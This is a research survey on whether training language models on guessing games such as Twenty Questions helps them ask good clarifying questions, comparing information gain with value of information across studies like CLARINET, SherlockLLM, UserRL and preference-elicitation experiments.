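### Finding a half-remembered book

*CLARINET* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a system for readers trying to find a book they only vaguely remember. The opening requests came from real readers on Goodreads, a website about books. One typical request describes a book by a former journalist, set in New York and involving a necklace. A search program ranks 1,877 books by how well they match the request. The system then asks nine questions, and after each answer a language model condenses the whole conversation into a new search query.

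To collect training examples, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write questions and also play the reader. The simulated reader could see the book's description but was told to answer vaguely. The researchers kept a question if its answer put the right book in the top ten or moved it up by ten places, then trained a small model to write similar questions. ΔBelief-RL later similarly judged a question by how much its answer helped identify a target already specified in the training program.

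| How the system chose its questions | Right book ranked first at the end | Right book ranked first at some point |
|---|---|---|
| At random from GPT-3.5's suggestions | 42% | 65% |
| Highest expected information gain | 49% | 68% |
| Largest expected change in belief | 50% | 78% |
| CLARINET | 59% | 76% |

Chi and colleagues emphasise the results at the end of the conversation, where CLARINET clearly leads. But a reader who recognises the book would stop as soon as it appeared, so the last column may be the better measure. The method that looks for the largest change in belief is slightly ahead in that column. It is also much slower, because it evaluates every suggested question at every turn, while CLARINET writes one question.

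CLARINET ranked the right book first at some point in 76% of searches but only 59% at the end, so in about 18% of searches, further questions pushed it out of first place. No people tested the system, and a simulated reader that has the description may be a poor substitute for someone remembering a book they read in third grade.

### SherlockLLM and the search for a face

*Sherlock Your Queries* (Yun, Schouten and Papadopoulos, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a questioner for similar searches, such as when a user wants a picture of a celebrity but can't recall the name. In its system, SherlockLLM, the language model Qwen2.5-7B asks yes-or-no questions, and a search program uses the answers to filter or rank the catalogue. Before each new question, the model receives a summary of the candidates that remain or rank highest. DeepSeek-V3.1 plays the user. It has a full description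 of the target and can reply yes, no or that it can't answer.

The researchers used three tasks:

- In *Guess Number*, the model has sixteen turns to find one of 100 consecutive whole numbers.
- In *Guess Who*, it has sixteen turns to find one of 36 characters, each described by nine attributes such as hair colour and occupation.
- In the image search, it looks for one celebrity photograph among 100 or 500. It succeeds if the photograph reaches the top five within 20 turns for the smaller set or 25 for the larger one.

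Training uses GRPO, and the score of a game is

$$R = \begin{cases} 2 + \bar{\epsilon} - 0.7\,\dfrac{T}{T_{\max}} & \text{if the model finds the target} \\[2mm] -2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where T is the number of turns used, T_max the limit and ε̄ the average score of the questions. For numbers and characters, a question's score is its expected information gain, which the program can calculate exactly because it has the complete list of candidates. This is impractical for photographs, so the program looks at the target's rank φ before and after the answer:

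$$\epsilon_t = \log \phi_{t-1} - \log \phi_t$$

Moving the right photograph from 40th place to 20th earns as much as moving it from tenth to fifth.

The table gives the success rate and the average number of turns.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B before training | SherlockLLM | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Guess Number* | 68%, 12.43 turns | 99%, 7.62 turns | 100%, 8.02 turns |
| *Guess Who* | 46%, 13.26 turns | 100%, 6.25 turns | 100%, 6.18 turns |
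| 100 photographs | 36%, 15.33 turns | 90%, 6.15 turns | 61%, 12.82 turns |
| 500 photographs | 23%, 21.52 turns | 69%, 12.21 turns | 36%, 19.96 turns |

A program that always picks the most informative question needs 6.64 turns for the numbers and 5.22 for the characters, so the trained model was within about one turn of it on both tasks. On the photographs, the trained model did far better than DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 96 times as many parameters.

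The reward for informative questions contributed little in *Guess Who*, the one task where the researchers tested it separately. With only the success bonus and the penalty for long games, the model found 99% of the characters and took 6.19 turns on average. With the information reward in place of the penalty, it also found 99% but took 7.55 turns. Yun and colleagues argue that combining all three is more robust, but the evidence for this is a difference of one percentage point in the success rate.

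Success depended heavily on the search program, because even a good question achieves little if the program handles the answer badly. Replacing the program with one that the researchers had fine-tuned on artificial dialogues raised the success rate from 90% to 100% with 100 photographs but lowered it from 69% to 27% with 500.

Yun and colleagues trained their model on 25 games for each possible target, so the tests apparently used characters and faces from the training games. This would contaminate a test of general questioning skill, but it matters less for a shop or an archive that wants a model to search its own catalogue. The simulated user is a more serious weakness, because it always remembers details that a real user might forget, such as whether the celebrity wore earrings.

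These two systems support using guessing games as training, but only for catalogue searches. They don't show that practice with common nouns helps a model find a book or a face, because both were trained directly on those searches.

### Naming the secret or making a good decision

A guessing game rewards the model for identifying the secret, whereas a user needs a good decision, which may depend on only a small part of what the assistant doesn't know. Decision theorists therefore judge a question by its value of information, which is how much better the final decision becomes, on average, because of the answer:

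$$\mathrm{VOI}(q) = \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,\max_d \mathrm{EU}(d \mid a) \;-\; \max_d \mathrm{EU}(d)$$

Here d is a possible decision, and EU(d) is its expected utility, the average value of its results to the user. The first term is the value of choosing the best decision after each answer, and the second is the value of choosing without asking.

Suppose an assistant has to order either dish A or dish B for a diner. The diner has a one-in-eight chance of being allergic to something in dish A and, independently, is equally likely to prefer blue or green. Dish A is worth 1 to a diner without the allergy and −9 to a diner with it. Dish B is worth 0.5 to anyone.

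If the assistant doesn't ask about the allergy, it should order dish B, because the expected value of dish A is 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × (−9) = −0.25. If it asks, it can order dish A in seven cases out of eight and dish B in the other, for an average of 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 0.5 = 0.9375.

| Question | Information gained | Expected value of the meal | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.5 | – |
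| Does the diner prefer blue or green? | 1 bit | 0.5 | 0 |
| Does the diner have the allergy? | about 0.54 bits | 0.9375 | 0.4375 |

The colour question provides nearly twice as much information but is worthless. If the assistant treats everything it doesn't know about the diner as the secret, rewarding it for expected information gain teaches it to ask about colour first.

A researcher who trains on games could instead make the secret the better dish, not the diner's full profile. The colour question then yields 0 bits and the allergy question 0.54, so the question with the higher information gain is the right one to ask. This works when the researcher knows in advance which decisions are possible, as in a catalogue search.

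Even then, information gain doesn't measure how much is at stake. Suppose the allergy is only a mild dislike, so that dish A is worth 0.4 to a diner who has it. The question still yields 0.54 bits about which dish is better. But ordering dish A without asking is now worth 0.925 on average, and asking raises this only to 0.9375, an increase 1/35 as large as with the allergy.

The two measures can differ within Twenty Questions too. With eight equally likely animals and one question left before the final guess, "Is it a mammal?" and "Is it a dog?" both raise the chance of winning from 1/8 to 1/4, although the mammal question gives almost twice as much information. The extra information is useful only if the player can ask another question.

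### Good decisions from a few answers

Researchers used value of information to choose questions long before language models. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) applied it to prenatal testing. The available tests for Down's syndrome increase the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how a woman feels about each possible outcome. The model had 108 outcomes, too many to ask about one by one.

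The program starts with a probability distribution over women's preferences, estimated from earlier interviews. It asks a woman the question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution with her answer and repeats. It stops when the expected loss from recommending the best option so far falls below a chosen limit, even if most of her preferences are still unknown.

The researchers tested the program on the recorded preferences of 51 pregnant women, so nobody gave it confused or contradictory answers. With the looser of two limits, it needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the woman's age, and its recommendations were an average of 0.01 to 0.04 worse than the best choice on a scale from 0 to 1. With the stricter limit, it needed an average of 5.9 to 9 questions, and the average loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. A few cases took as many as 16 questions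 or had a loss as high as 0.28.

Recommender systems use the same measure. *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, by Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, describes it as effective for choosing questions and develops versions that don't need an explicit probability model of the user's preferences.

Like expected information gain, value of information can mislead a program that looks only one question ahead. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) gives an example with six items in a circle, where the user likes two neighbouring items and dislikes the rest. The system can choose a safe alternative worth about 0.75, or it can choose any neighbouring pair and get one of the two items at random. The pair is worth about 0.95 if the user likes both items.

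If the user says they like item 6, two pairs are still possible, and the better gamble is worth only about 0.73. If they dislike item 6, the gambles are worth even less. The system would choose the safe alternative after either answer, so the question has no immediate value, and a short-sighted program never asks it. But two or three questions are enough to identify the right pair.

This example favours the training methods based on information gain. The question about item 6 yields about 0.92 bits, so a model trained to seek information would ask it and go on to find the pair. Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole sequence of questions by treating it as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. In his early experiments, the program sometimes looped or asked nonsensical questions because its estimates of future value were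 too rough. Information gain is easier to compute and is a reasonable substitute when most of the uncertainty matters to the decision.

### When several results would do

A guessing game has one secret object, but a user may be happy with any of several results. Suppose a user would enjoy four of the eight films showing tonight, and the assistant has no idea which. There are 70 possible sets of four, so identifying the right one takes more than six yes-or-no questions on average. Suggesting films one at a time until the user accepts one takes an average of 1.8 suggestions. A model that has learned to identify the whole set before suggesting anything would waste most of its questions.

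Training on a single correct answer can also penalise good questions. A user might be equally happy in Greece or Portugal when the training data list only Portugal. A question that leads the model towards Greece lowers the probability it assigns to Portugal, so ΔBelief-RL gives the question no credit, and the outcome reward counts Greece as a failure. Auzina and colleagues warn that training against a single reference answer may make a model's output less varied when several solutions are acceptable. They also leave open whether the probability of one fixed answer reflects what a model believes in more subjective tasks.

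Part of this is easy to fix. The program could accept any answer on a list and reward a rise in the list's combined probability. Yun and colleagues' image search already does something similar by counting a search as successful if the target image is in the model's top five. But somebody has to write the list, and for open requests such as a dinner recipe or a picture of a family at breakfast, no list can contain every acceptable result.

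### When the user doesn't know yet

In Twenty Questions, the answerer chooses the secret before the first question, and no question can change it. Users, however, often start with only a rough idea of what they want. *DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson. The first draft sounds too neutral, so the user suggests a unique tone. The assistant asks what kind, but the user doesn't know. An emotional draft is too much, and a toned-down one is too distant. The user realises only after several more attempts that the essay should be restrained but still personally revealing. The user couldn't have given this answer if the assistant had asked about the tone at the start.

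Psychologists have evidence that people form some preferences while answering questions about them. In experiments published in 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people a choice between a bet with a likely small win and a bet with an unlikely large one. Many chose the first bet but set a higher price on the second, so their preference depended on how the researchers asked. Slovic later described such preferences as constructed, meaning that people form them during the decision instead of recalling them.

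Chajewska and colleagues report similar problems in medicine. Different ways of asking produce very different values for the same person, and even the order of the options can affect the result. A patient's stated attitude to a risk may depend on the previous question, while a secret object such as a printer stays the same whatever the model asks.

Kim and colleagues try to train models for users like this. They start with an existing story, article or drawing and have a language model list the requirements that the work meets. The model then arranges these in a tree from vague to specific, such as from "an animal" to "a pet" to "a cat". The simulated user starts with only the vaguest requirements and can't ask for the others until the assistant brings them up, by asking about them directly or showing a draft that meets them. Suggestions that are close but wrong can also help the user gradually.

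The reward for a reply is the number of wishes it helps the user discover, minus a penalty of at most 1 for excessive length. Kim and colleagues used this reward to select example conversations for imitation and to rank pairs of replies for preference training. In one version, they also used it for GRPO. The table shows results for creative writing after five turns. It includes CollabLLM, an earlier model that learned to collaborate with users mainly by asking clarifying questions. The discovery score excludes wishes that all or none of the models uncovered.

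| Model | Discovery score | Specific wishes met in the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.2 | 30.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, told to help users discover what they want | 37.7 | 26.4 |
| CollabLLM | 37.3 | 28.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after imitation and preference training | 42.4 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.2 | 30.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, told to help users discover what they want | 39.0 | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B after all three kinds of training | 45.2 | 33.7 |

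Training helped both models discover more wishes, but only the Qwen model's final texts met more of them. Kim and colleagues attribute the poor results of CollabLLM and the instructed Llama to clarifying questions that the simulated users couldn't answer. The instructed Qwen model did better because it offered concrete options.

Open questions fail partly because the simulation's rules prevent the user from answering them. Under these rules, "What kind of pet?" reveals nothing, but a question that names the right option, such as "Would you like a cat?", reveals the user's wish for a cat. Twenty Questions trains a model to ask questions that name an option, which may help with someone who can recognise a good option but can't describe one, though Kim and colleagues didn't test a model trained on guessing games.

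Their simulated user also resembles the answerer in a game more than the word "discover" suggests, because the whole tree exists before the conversation begins and the assistant can only uncover what is in it. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and distinguish discovering a wish from constructing one. They also assume that users never change their minds, but they found a real reversal in only four of 75 conversations with people.

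If a user forms a preference during the conversation, the assistant's questions can influence it. For example, a user may want a cat because the assistant asked about one. Neither a guessing game nor Kim and colleagues' tree can teach a model to be careful about this, because in both the right answer is fixed before the model asks anything.

### Answers that are long, vague or wrong

A user may tell a long story, say "something like that" or misremember a detail. Games such as *Guess My City* include some answers like these, but the harder part is deciding how far to trust each answer.

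Chi and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in the book search, using randomly chosen questions in both. In one version, the program updated the probability of each book after every answer, as in the example with the eight animals. In the other, a language model summarised the whole conversation and the program searched again with the summary. After nine questions, the right book ranked first in 27% of searches with the step-by-step updates and 42% with the summaries.

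With the step-by-step updates, the right book ranked lower as the number of questions grew. Chi and colleagues explain that a single mistaken or misunderstood answer could shift the probabilities so far that later answers couldn't correct them.

Wrong answers can also make an informative question worthless. If the diner gives the wrong answer about the allergy one time in ten, the value of the question falls from 0.4375 to 0.275. Above an error rate of about 27%, the value is zero, because dish A remains too risky even when the diner says there is no problem. The question's expected information gain is still positive, since the answer changes the probability of an allergy.

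### What a question costs the user

Most of the games penalise every question equally, either by a fixed amount or by using up one of twenty turns. Boutilier's model gives each question its own penalty, which can reflect mental effort, time and computing, and a question is worth asking only if its value is higher than its penalty. For the diner, an allergy question would be worth asking at any penalty below 0.4375, while a colour question would never be worth asking.

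Some questions can take much more effort to answer than others. A standard question in medical interviews is whether the person would take a drug that cures their condition with a certain probability and otherwise kills them painlessly. This is much harder to answer than whether an object is man-made. Chajewska and colleagues note that such questions are hardest when the two options seem almost equally good, and that answering another question about the same outcome is easier than returning to an outcome discussed earlier.

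Game designers could include these differences by giving difficult questions a larger penalty. The calculation is simple, but the size of each penalty would have to come from people, because a simulated answerer doesn't get tired. If every question has the same penalty, a model isn't rewarded for choosing an easy question over a difficult one that is slightly more informative.

### Requests that need no question

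Many real requests are clear enough to answer at once, without the questions that a guessing game requires. In Chi and colleagues' test, the system ranked the right book first for 31% of the requests before it had asked anything, but it still asked its nine questions.

Guessing games teach a model to stop asking questions at some point, because it has to decide when to guess. Developers could extend this by adding episodes in which the opening message already contains the secret, so the best move is to answer immediately. These episodes would be easy to add and would probably discourage the most obviously unnecessary questions.

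Twenty Questions gives a model little chance to learn to leave small uncertainties alone, because a model that is still unsure of the word can lose the game. Suppose only one diner in a thousand has the allergy. Dish A is then worth 0.99 on average without asking, and asking adds less than 0.01. If the diner values the time and patience it takes to answer at 0.02, the assistant should order the dish, even though it doesn't know for certain that the diner can eat it.

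## Evidence from preference tasks and real people

Even the closest studies do not fully test game training on real people's preferences. Most involve real people but no game training. The only one that uses game training also trains on preference tasks, and its human participants only played games.

### Eight environments with a simulated user

In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) built eight environments in which a model can talk to a user, search for information or submit an answer, though not every environment allows all three. They trained on five and kept the other three for testing. One of the eight is the guessing game that Yao and colleagues later used to test BAO.

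| Environment | What the model has to do | Test cases | Used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Telepathy-Gym* | Identify an entity from yes, no or maybe answers | 41 | No |
| *Intent-Gym* | Ask about the details missing from a vague request | 40 | No |
| *Search-Gym* | Answer general questions with a web search | 125 | No |
| *Travel-Gym* | Learn a traveller's preferences and choose bookings | 471 | Yes |
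| *Turtle-Gym* | Work out the hidden story behind a puzzle | 48 | Yes |
| *Function-Gym* | Work out a hidden formula by testing numbers | 78 | Yes |
| *Persuade-Gym* | Argue a user out of an opinion | 42 | Yes |
| *Tau-Gym* | Handle shop and airline requests with software tools | 165 | Yes |

*Travel-Gym* and *Intent-Gym* come closest to what an assistant does. In *Travel-Gym*, the user has preferences about things such as flights, hotels and restaurants, and reveals them only when asked a specific enough question. The model must then search for options and pick the ones that fit. It scores 1 for picking the best option and 0.8 for an acceptable one.

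In *Intent-Gym*, each request comes with a hidden list of missing details, rated by importance. A question about a very important detail earns 1 point, one about a moderately important detail 0.7, and one about a minor detail 0.4. A question that covers several details loses 0.2 points for each extra one. One language model call writes the user's reply without seeing the list, and another decides which details the question covered.

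The model is therefore scored on its question, whatever the user replies, and never has to carry out the request. It could do well by knowing what people usually leave out, such as the dates and budget for a trip. That knowledge is useful to an assistant, but using each answer to choose the next question is a different skill.

### Are good guessers also good at finding out intent?

Qian and colleagues tested seven models without their training and several versions of Qwen3 with it. The table shows all seven, plus the best of the trained versions at each size. *Intent-Gym* scores can exceed 1 because a conversation earns points for several details.

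| Model | *Telepathy-Gym* | *Intent-Gym* | *Travel-Gym* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.90 | 1.59 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 1.69 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.59 | 1.70 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.56 | 1.83 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.49 | 1.74 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 0.61 | 1.81 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 0.56 | 1.82 | 0.57 |

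A rank correlation shows how far two tests put the models in the same order. It is 1 if the order is identical, around 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The paper doesn't report any, but simple arithmetic on its published scores gives the following values:

| Models included | Guessing and travel | Guessing and intent |
|---|---|---|
| Seven untrained models | 0.96 | 0.14 |
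| The same without GPT-4o-mini | 0.94 | −0.37 |
| All fifteen, including eight trained versions | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Among the untrained models, those that guessed better also scored higher on *Travel-Gym*. This could reflect general ability, since the benchmark also requires a model to use a search tool and compare the results. A high final score also doesn't always come from asking good questions. Huang and colleagues found that a 30-billion-parameter model could answer roughly 60–70% of MediQ's medical cases correctly before asking the patient anything.

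Models' scores on the guessing game show almost no relation to their scores on the vague requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro named 37 of the 41 entities, more than any other model, but came second to last on the vague requests. However, that test had only 40 requests, and six of the seven models scored between 1.59 and 1.90, so small changes could alter their ranking. The comparison doesn't support the idea that a guessing score predicts skill with vague requests, but it is too small to rule it out.

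The trained models' results weaken the link between guessing and travel scores. All eight did better than GPT-4o at *Travel-Gym*, which was part of their training, but none came close to it at guessing. The best trained version of the 4-billion-parameter model raised its travel score from 0.14 to 0.51 but found only 25 entities, up from 20. A model can evidently get much better at eliciting one kind of preference without becoming an outstanding guesser.

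Improvement on the environments kept for testing was also uneven. The researchers trained four versions of the 4-billion-parameter model, which differed only in how training assigned rewards. Two versions found five or six more entities than the original, one found the same number and one found one fewer. On vague requests, only one version scored higher than the original, at 1.81 compared with 1.74.

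Even a large gain on *Intent-Gym* would not show that games had caused it, because the training mixed two puzzle games with travel planning, persuasion and customer service. The models had also first imitated about 1,000 conversations by GPT-4o. Any improvement on *Telepathy-Gym* would be transfer in the wrong direction, from other tasks to a guessing game. A much more informative experiment would be to train one model on only *Turtle-Gym* and *Function-Gym*, then test it on *Intent-Gym* and *Travel-Gym*. The code and data for this experiment are already public.

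### Scoring the conversation or its turns

The four training versions were mainly a study of rewards. Qian and colleagues calculated the conversation score that GRPO requires in two ways from the rewards r₁, r₂ and so on that the model received on successive turns:

$$R_{\text{sum}} = \sum_t r_t \qquad\qquad R_{\text{discounted}} = \sum_t 0.8^{\,t-1}\, r_t$$

When rewards are summed without a discount, a correct guess earns 1 point on any turn. Discounting keeps the reward at 1 on the first turn but reduces it to 0.41 on the fifth and 0.13 on the tenth, so the model learns to prefer reaching the same result in fewer turns.

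The researchers also varied how they divided credit among the turns of a conversation. They gave every turn the same credit, credited each turn with the rewards that followed it, or rescaled each turn's own reward so that even a turn without a reward received some credit. The last two columns show average scores over all 1,010 test cases.

| Score for the conversation | Credit for each turn | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
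|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | The same for every turn | 0.466 | 0.508 |
| Discounted | The same for every turn | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Discounted | Based on the rewards that followed | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Discounted | Based on the turn's own rescaled reward | 0.515 | 0.534 |

Switching from the sum to the discounted score added about 0.06 for both models. The method of assigning credit to turns made a difference of at most 0.04, and giving every turn the same credit worked best. Qian and colleagues conclude that scoring the whole conversation well matters more than giving its turns different credit. The figures support this, though the margin is modest and nearly half of the test cases come from *Travel-Gym*.

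This is compatible with the results of Auzina and colleagues, whose models improved when each question earned its own reward, because ΔBelief-RL adds new information about every question, whereas UserRL only redistributes the rewards for completing parts of the task. In *Telepathy-Gym*, a question that rules out half the candidates earns nothing, just like a useless one, and none of UserRL's methods can distinguish the two. The UserRL researchers call for more precise rewards that reflect what each turn contributes to the result.

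### Real players who gave hints

Qian and colleagues then replaced the simulated user with people in two games, *Telepathy-Gym* and *Turtle-Gym*. Five doctoral students in computer science volunteered and divided the tasks among themselves. They judged the model's questions and answers and were told not to give away the solution.

Both models did better with the students as the user than with GPT-4o. In *Telepathy-Gym*, the 4-billion-parameter model found 32 of the 41 entities with the students, compared with 25 with GPT-4o, and the 8-billion-parameter model found 32, compared with 23. In *Turtle-Gym*, the smaller model scored 0.30 with the students and 0.18 with GPT-4o.

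A possible reason, based on the conversation logs, is that GPT-4o usually replied with a single word, while the students often added something useful, such as "The event kind of happens in the past, but not that far". The researchers think people naturally treat the model as a partner in a cooperative game. They describe the test as preliminary and note that other participants might behave differently.

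Models trained with a simulated user could use these hints, which is encouraging because the 2018 program that guessed famous people had done worse with real players than with simulated ones. But hints also make the game easier, so the higher scores don't mean that the models asked better questions. No untrained model played with the students, so we don't know how much the training helped. The models also didn't have to find out what the students themselves wanted, because the researchers had given each student a secret answer.

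### Yes-or-no questions about real preferences

In two earlier studies, GPT-4 asked people about their own preferences, though it had no game training. The first, *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), had 388 participants and covered three subjects on which people differ: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like.

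Most participants spent up to five minutes answering GPT-4's questions or writing a paragraph about their preferences. Two further groups, who were asked about articles, labelled existing examples instead. Everyone then judged new cases, and GPT-4 predicted these judgements from what the participant had written. The researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual answer, and how quickly that probability rose during the five minutes.

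GPT-4 asked yes-or-no questions, open questions or questions about a concrete case, such as whether the participant would read a particular article. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than the written paragraphs on all three subjects, although the study was too small to establish the difference for the bread question. Open questions did significantly better than labelled examples at predicting which articles people would read. Participants generally found answering questions, especially yes-or-no ones, less demanding than writing a paragraph.

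Yes-or-no questions, the kind a model practises in Twenty Questions, can therefore work for preferences. But Li and colleagues let participants answer in as much detail as they liked. One participant, asked about political articles, said they tried to avoid politics but sometimes read such articles. In the game, they would have had to answer yes or no. The test may also have favoured yes-or-no questions, because people can answer many of them in five minutes and the new cases also called for a yes or no.

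Questions helped partly because people described their preferences badly. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. On average, participants rated how well their paragraphs covered their preferences at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the new articles and 3.9 afterwards.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with GPT-4 playing each participant from a short description of a person or a set of views. For articles and email addresses, the methods that worked well with the simulated participants generally also worked well with the real ones, but this was not true for the bread question. Results from simulated customers and patients may therefore hold for real people on some topics but not others, and only a comparison with real people can show which.

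### Choosing questions by information gain

The second study, *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024), tested whether expected information gain improves questions about real preferences. Its system, OPEN, predicts which news articles a person would rather read.

GPT-4 first lists ten features of articles, such as whether an article is about science. The program represents a person's taste as ten unknown weights, one for each feature, and asks the person to choose between two options that have two features each. There are 45 such options and so 990 possible comparisons. If u is the sum of the weights for an option's features, the program assumes that the person chooses option A over option B with probability

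$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

An advantage of 1 for option A gives a probability of about 73% that the user will choose it, so one surprising choice doesn't rule anything out. The program picks the comparison that should reveal the most about the weights, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with two example articles. The program updates the weights after each choice.

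About 40 people tried each version of the system, answering questions for five minutes and then choosing between articles in 15 pairs from the *New York Times*. When the program made the predictions, comparisons chosen for their information gain worked better than comparisons chosen by GPT-4. This is the best evidence in these studies that information gain, the measure behind ASIG and AR-BED, is useful with real people's preferences. However, the program calculated it over ten fixed features, and no model was trained to ask questions with high information gain.

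Open questions complicate the result, because when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open questions did far better than either kind of comparison. The best combination overall was still OPEN's comparisons with OPEN's predictions, but OPEN can't use the answers to open questions. The best kind of question therefore depended on what the system could do with the replies, and a guessing game with one-word answers hardly tests that.

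A question can be highly informative in theory and still fail because the person doesn't understand it. One group of participants received the informative comparisons as bare lists of features, without GPT-4's wording, and their answers led to much worse predictions. One of them reported being "thoroughly confused". Among those who were asked GPT-4's open questions instead, some complained that the questions were repetitive, and one said the chatbot seemed to follow its own agenda.

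Both studies used GPT-4 with participants in the United States, and newer models may ask better open questions.

### Guessing games with people

White, Poesia and colleagues (2021), in *Open-domain clarification question generation without question examples*, had people play a guessing game in which a program tried to identify which of several photographs a person had in mind. The program had never seen examples of questions. It wrote captions for the photographs, turned parts of the captions into questions about what was in the picture, and chose the question with the highest expected information gain.

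Forty people recruited online each played ten games and could answer yes, no or "N/A". With ten photographs and no other information, the program picked the right one 75.5% of the time, compared with 10% before it asked anything. It asked 6.4 questions on average.

A second experiment was closer to what an assistant does. The person first described the photograph, and the program then asked questions to clear up what the description had left uncertain. With 25 photographs, it was right 58.5% of the time from the description alone and 75.0% after its questions. It needed about seven questions to gain those 16.5 points, and many users would find that too many. The comparison shows that asking questions helped, but not whether training on games did.

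*Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) compares people's questions with those of newer models in a game called *Collaborative Battleship*. One player searches an eight-by-eight grid for ships, and on each turn either fires at a square or asks a question. A partner who can see the whole grid answers yes or no. The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people. Pairs that asked more questions generally aimed better, with a correlation of 0.68.

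About 18.5% of the questions from Llama-4-Scout, an open model from Meta, and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o could not provide any new information. Grand and colleagues improved the models without further training by adding a program that generates possible arrangements of ships and picks the question with the highest information gain. The program then compares the best shot's chance of a hit now with the average chance for the best shot after an answer. If the chance is 30% now and would average 50% after the question, the program asks it, unless it heavily discounts the later shot.

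With these additions, Llama-4-Scout's win rate against people rose from 8% to 82%, and it beat GPT-5 in 67% of games at about one hundredth of the cost. The result shows that a weak questioner can gain a lot from choosing questions well. It is weaker evidence about how models would do when talking to people, because people in the study played with each other and models played with other models.

The study also tested 15 models as answerers on questions people had asked. People answered 92.5% correctly. GPT-4o-mini, which plays the answerer in most of PAPRIKA's conversational games, answered 52.5% correctly, which is close to chance. Reading a grid is harder for it than answering questions about common objects, so its error rate in Twenty Questions is probably far lower.

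The models did noticeably worse on questions that depended on earlier moves or on the conversation, such as "Should I keep firing up?", while people answered these about as well as other questions. Real conversations are full of such questions, so a simulated user that misunderstands them would penalise a model for asking naturally.

### One method for games, opinions and students

*Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (Wang, Zollo and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to Twenty Questions, opinion polls and student assessment. The method chooses questions whose answers should help predict a person's answers to other questions, without requiring a list of secrets or a description of everything the person believes.

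A language model first learns from many past sequences of questions and answers, each from one person or object. It then simulates possible replies to each new question to estimate the question's expected information gain about the answers still to be predicted, rather than about a list of secrets. A pollster could use the method to choose five questions whose answers help predict a person's views on a thousand others. If a student can't divide 3.9 litres of juice among 13 friends, a tutor could ask simpler questions about division and about decimals to find out which caused the mistake.

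The method handles traits such as a person's political views or mathematical ability, which have no single name to guess, unlike the answer in a guessing game. It also separates uncertainty that more questions could remove from variation in a person's answers that would remain regardless. Wang and colleagues report that the method consistently did better than the alternatives they tested in all three areas.

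The result shows that the same way of choosing questions can be useful in games and surveys. It doesn't show that practice in one improves the other, because the method relies on past answers from the kind of people or objects it will ask about. To test for transfer, the researchers could train the model only on Twenty Questions and see whether it chose better poll questions than the original model.
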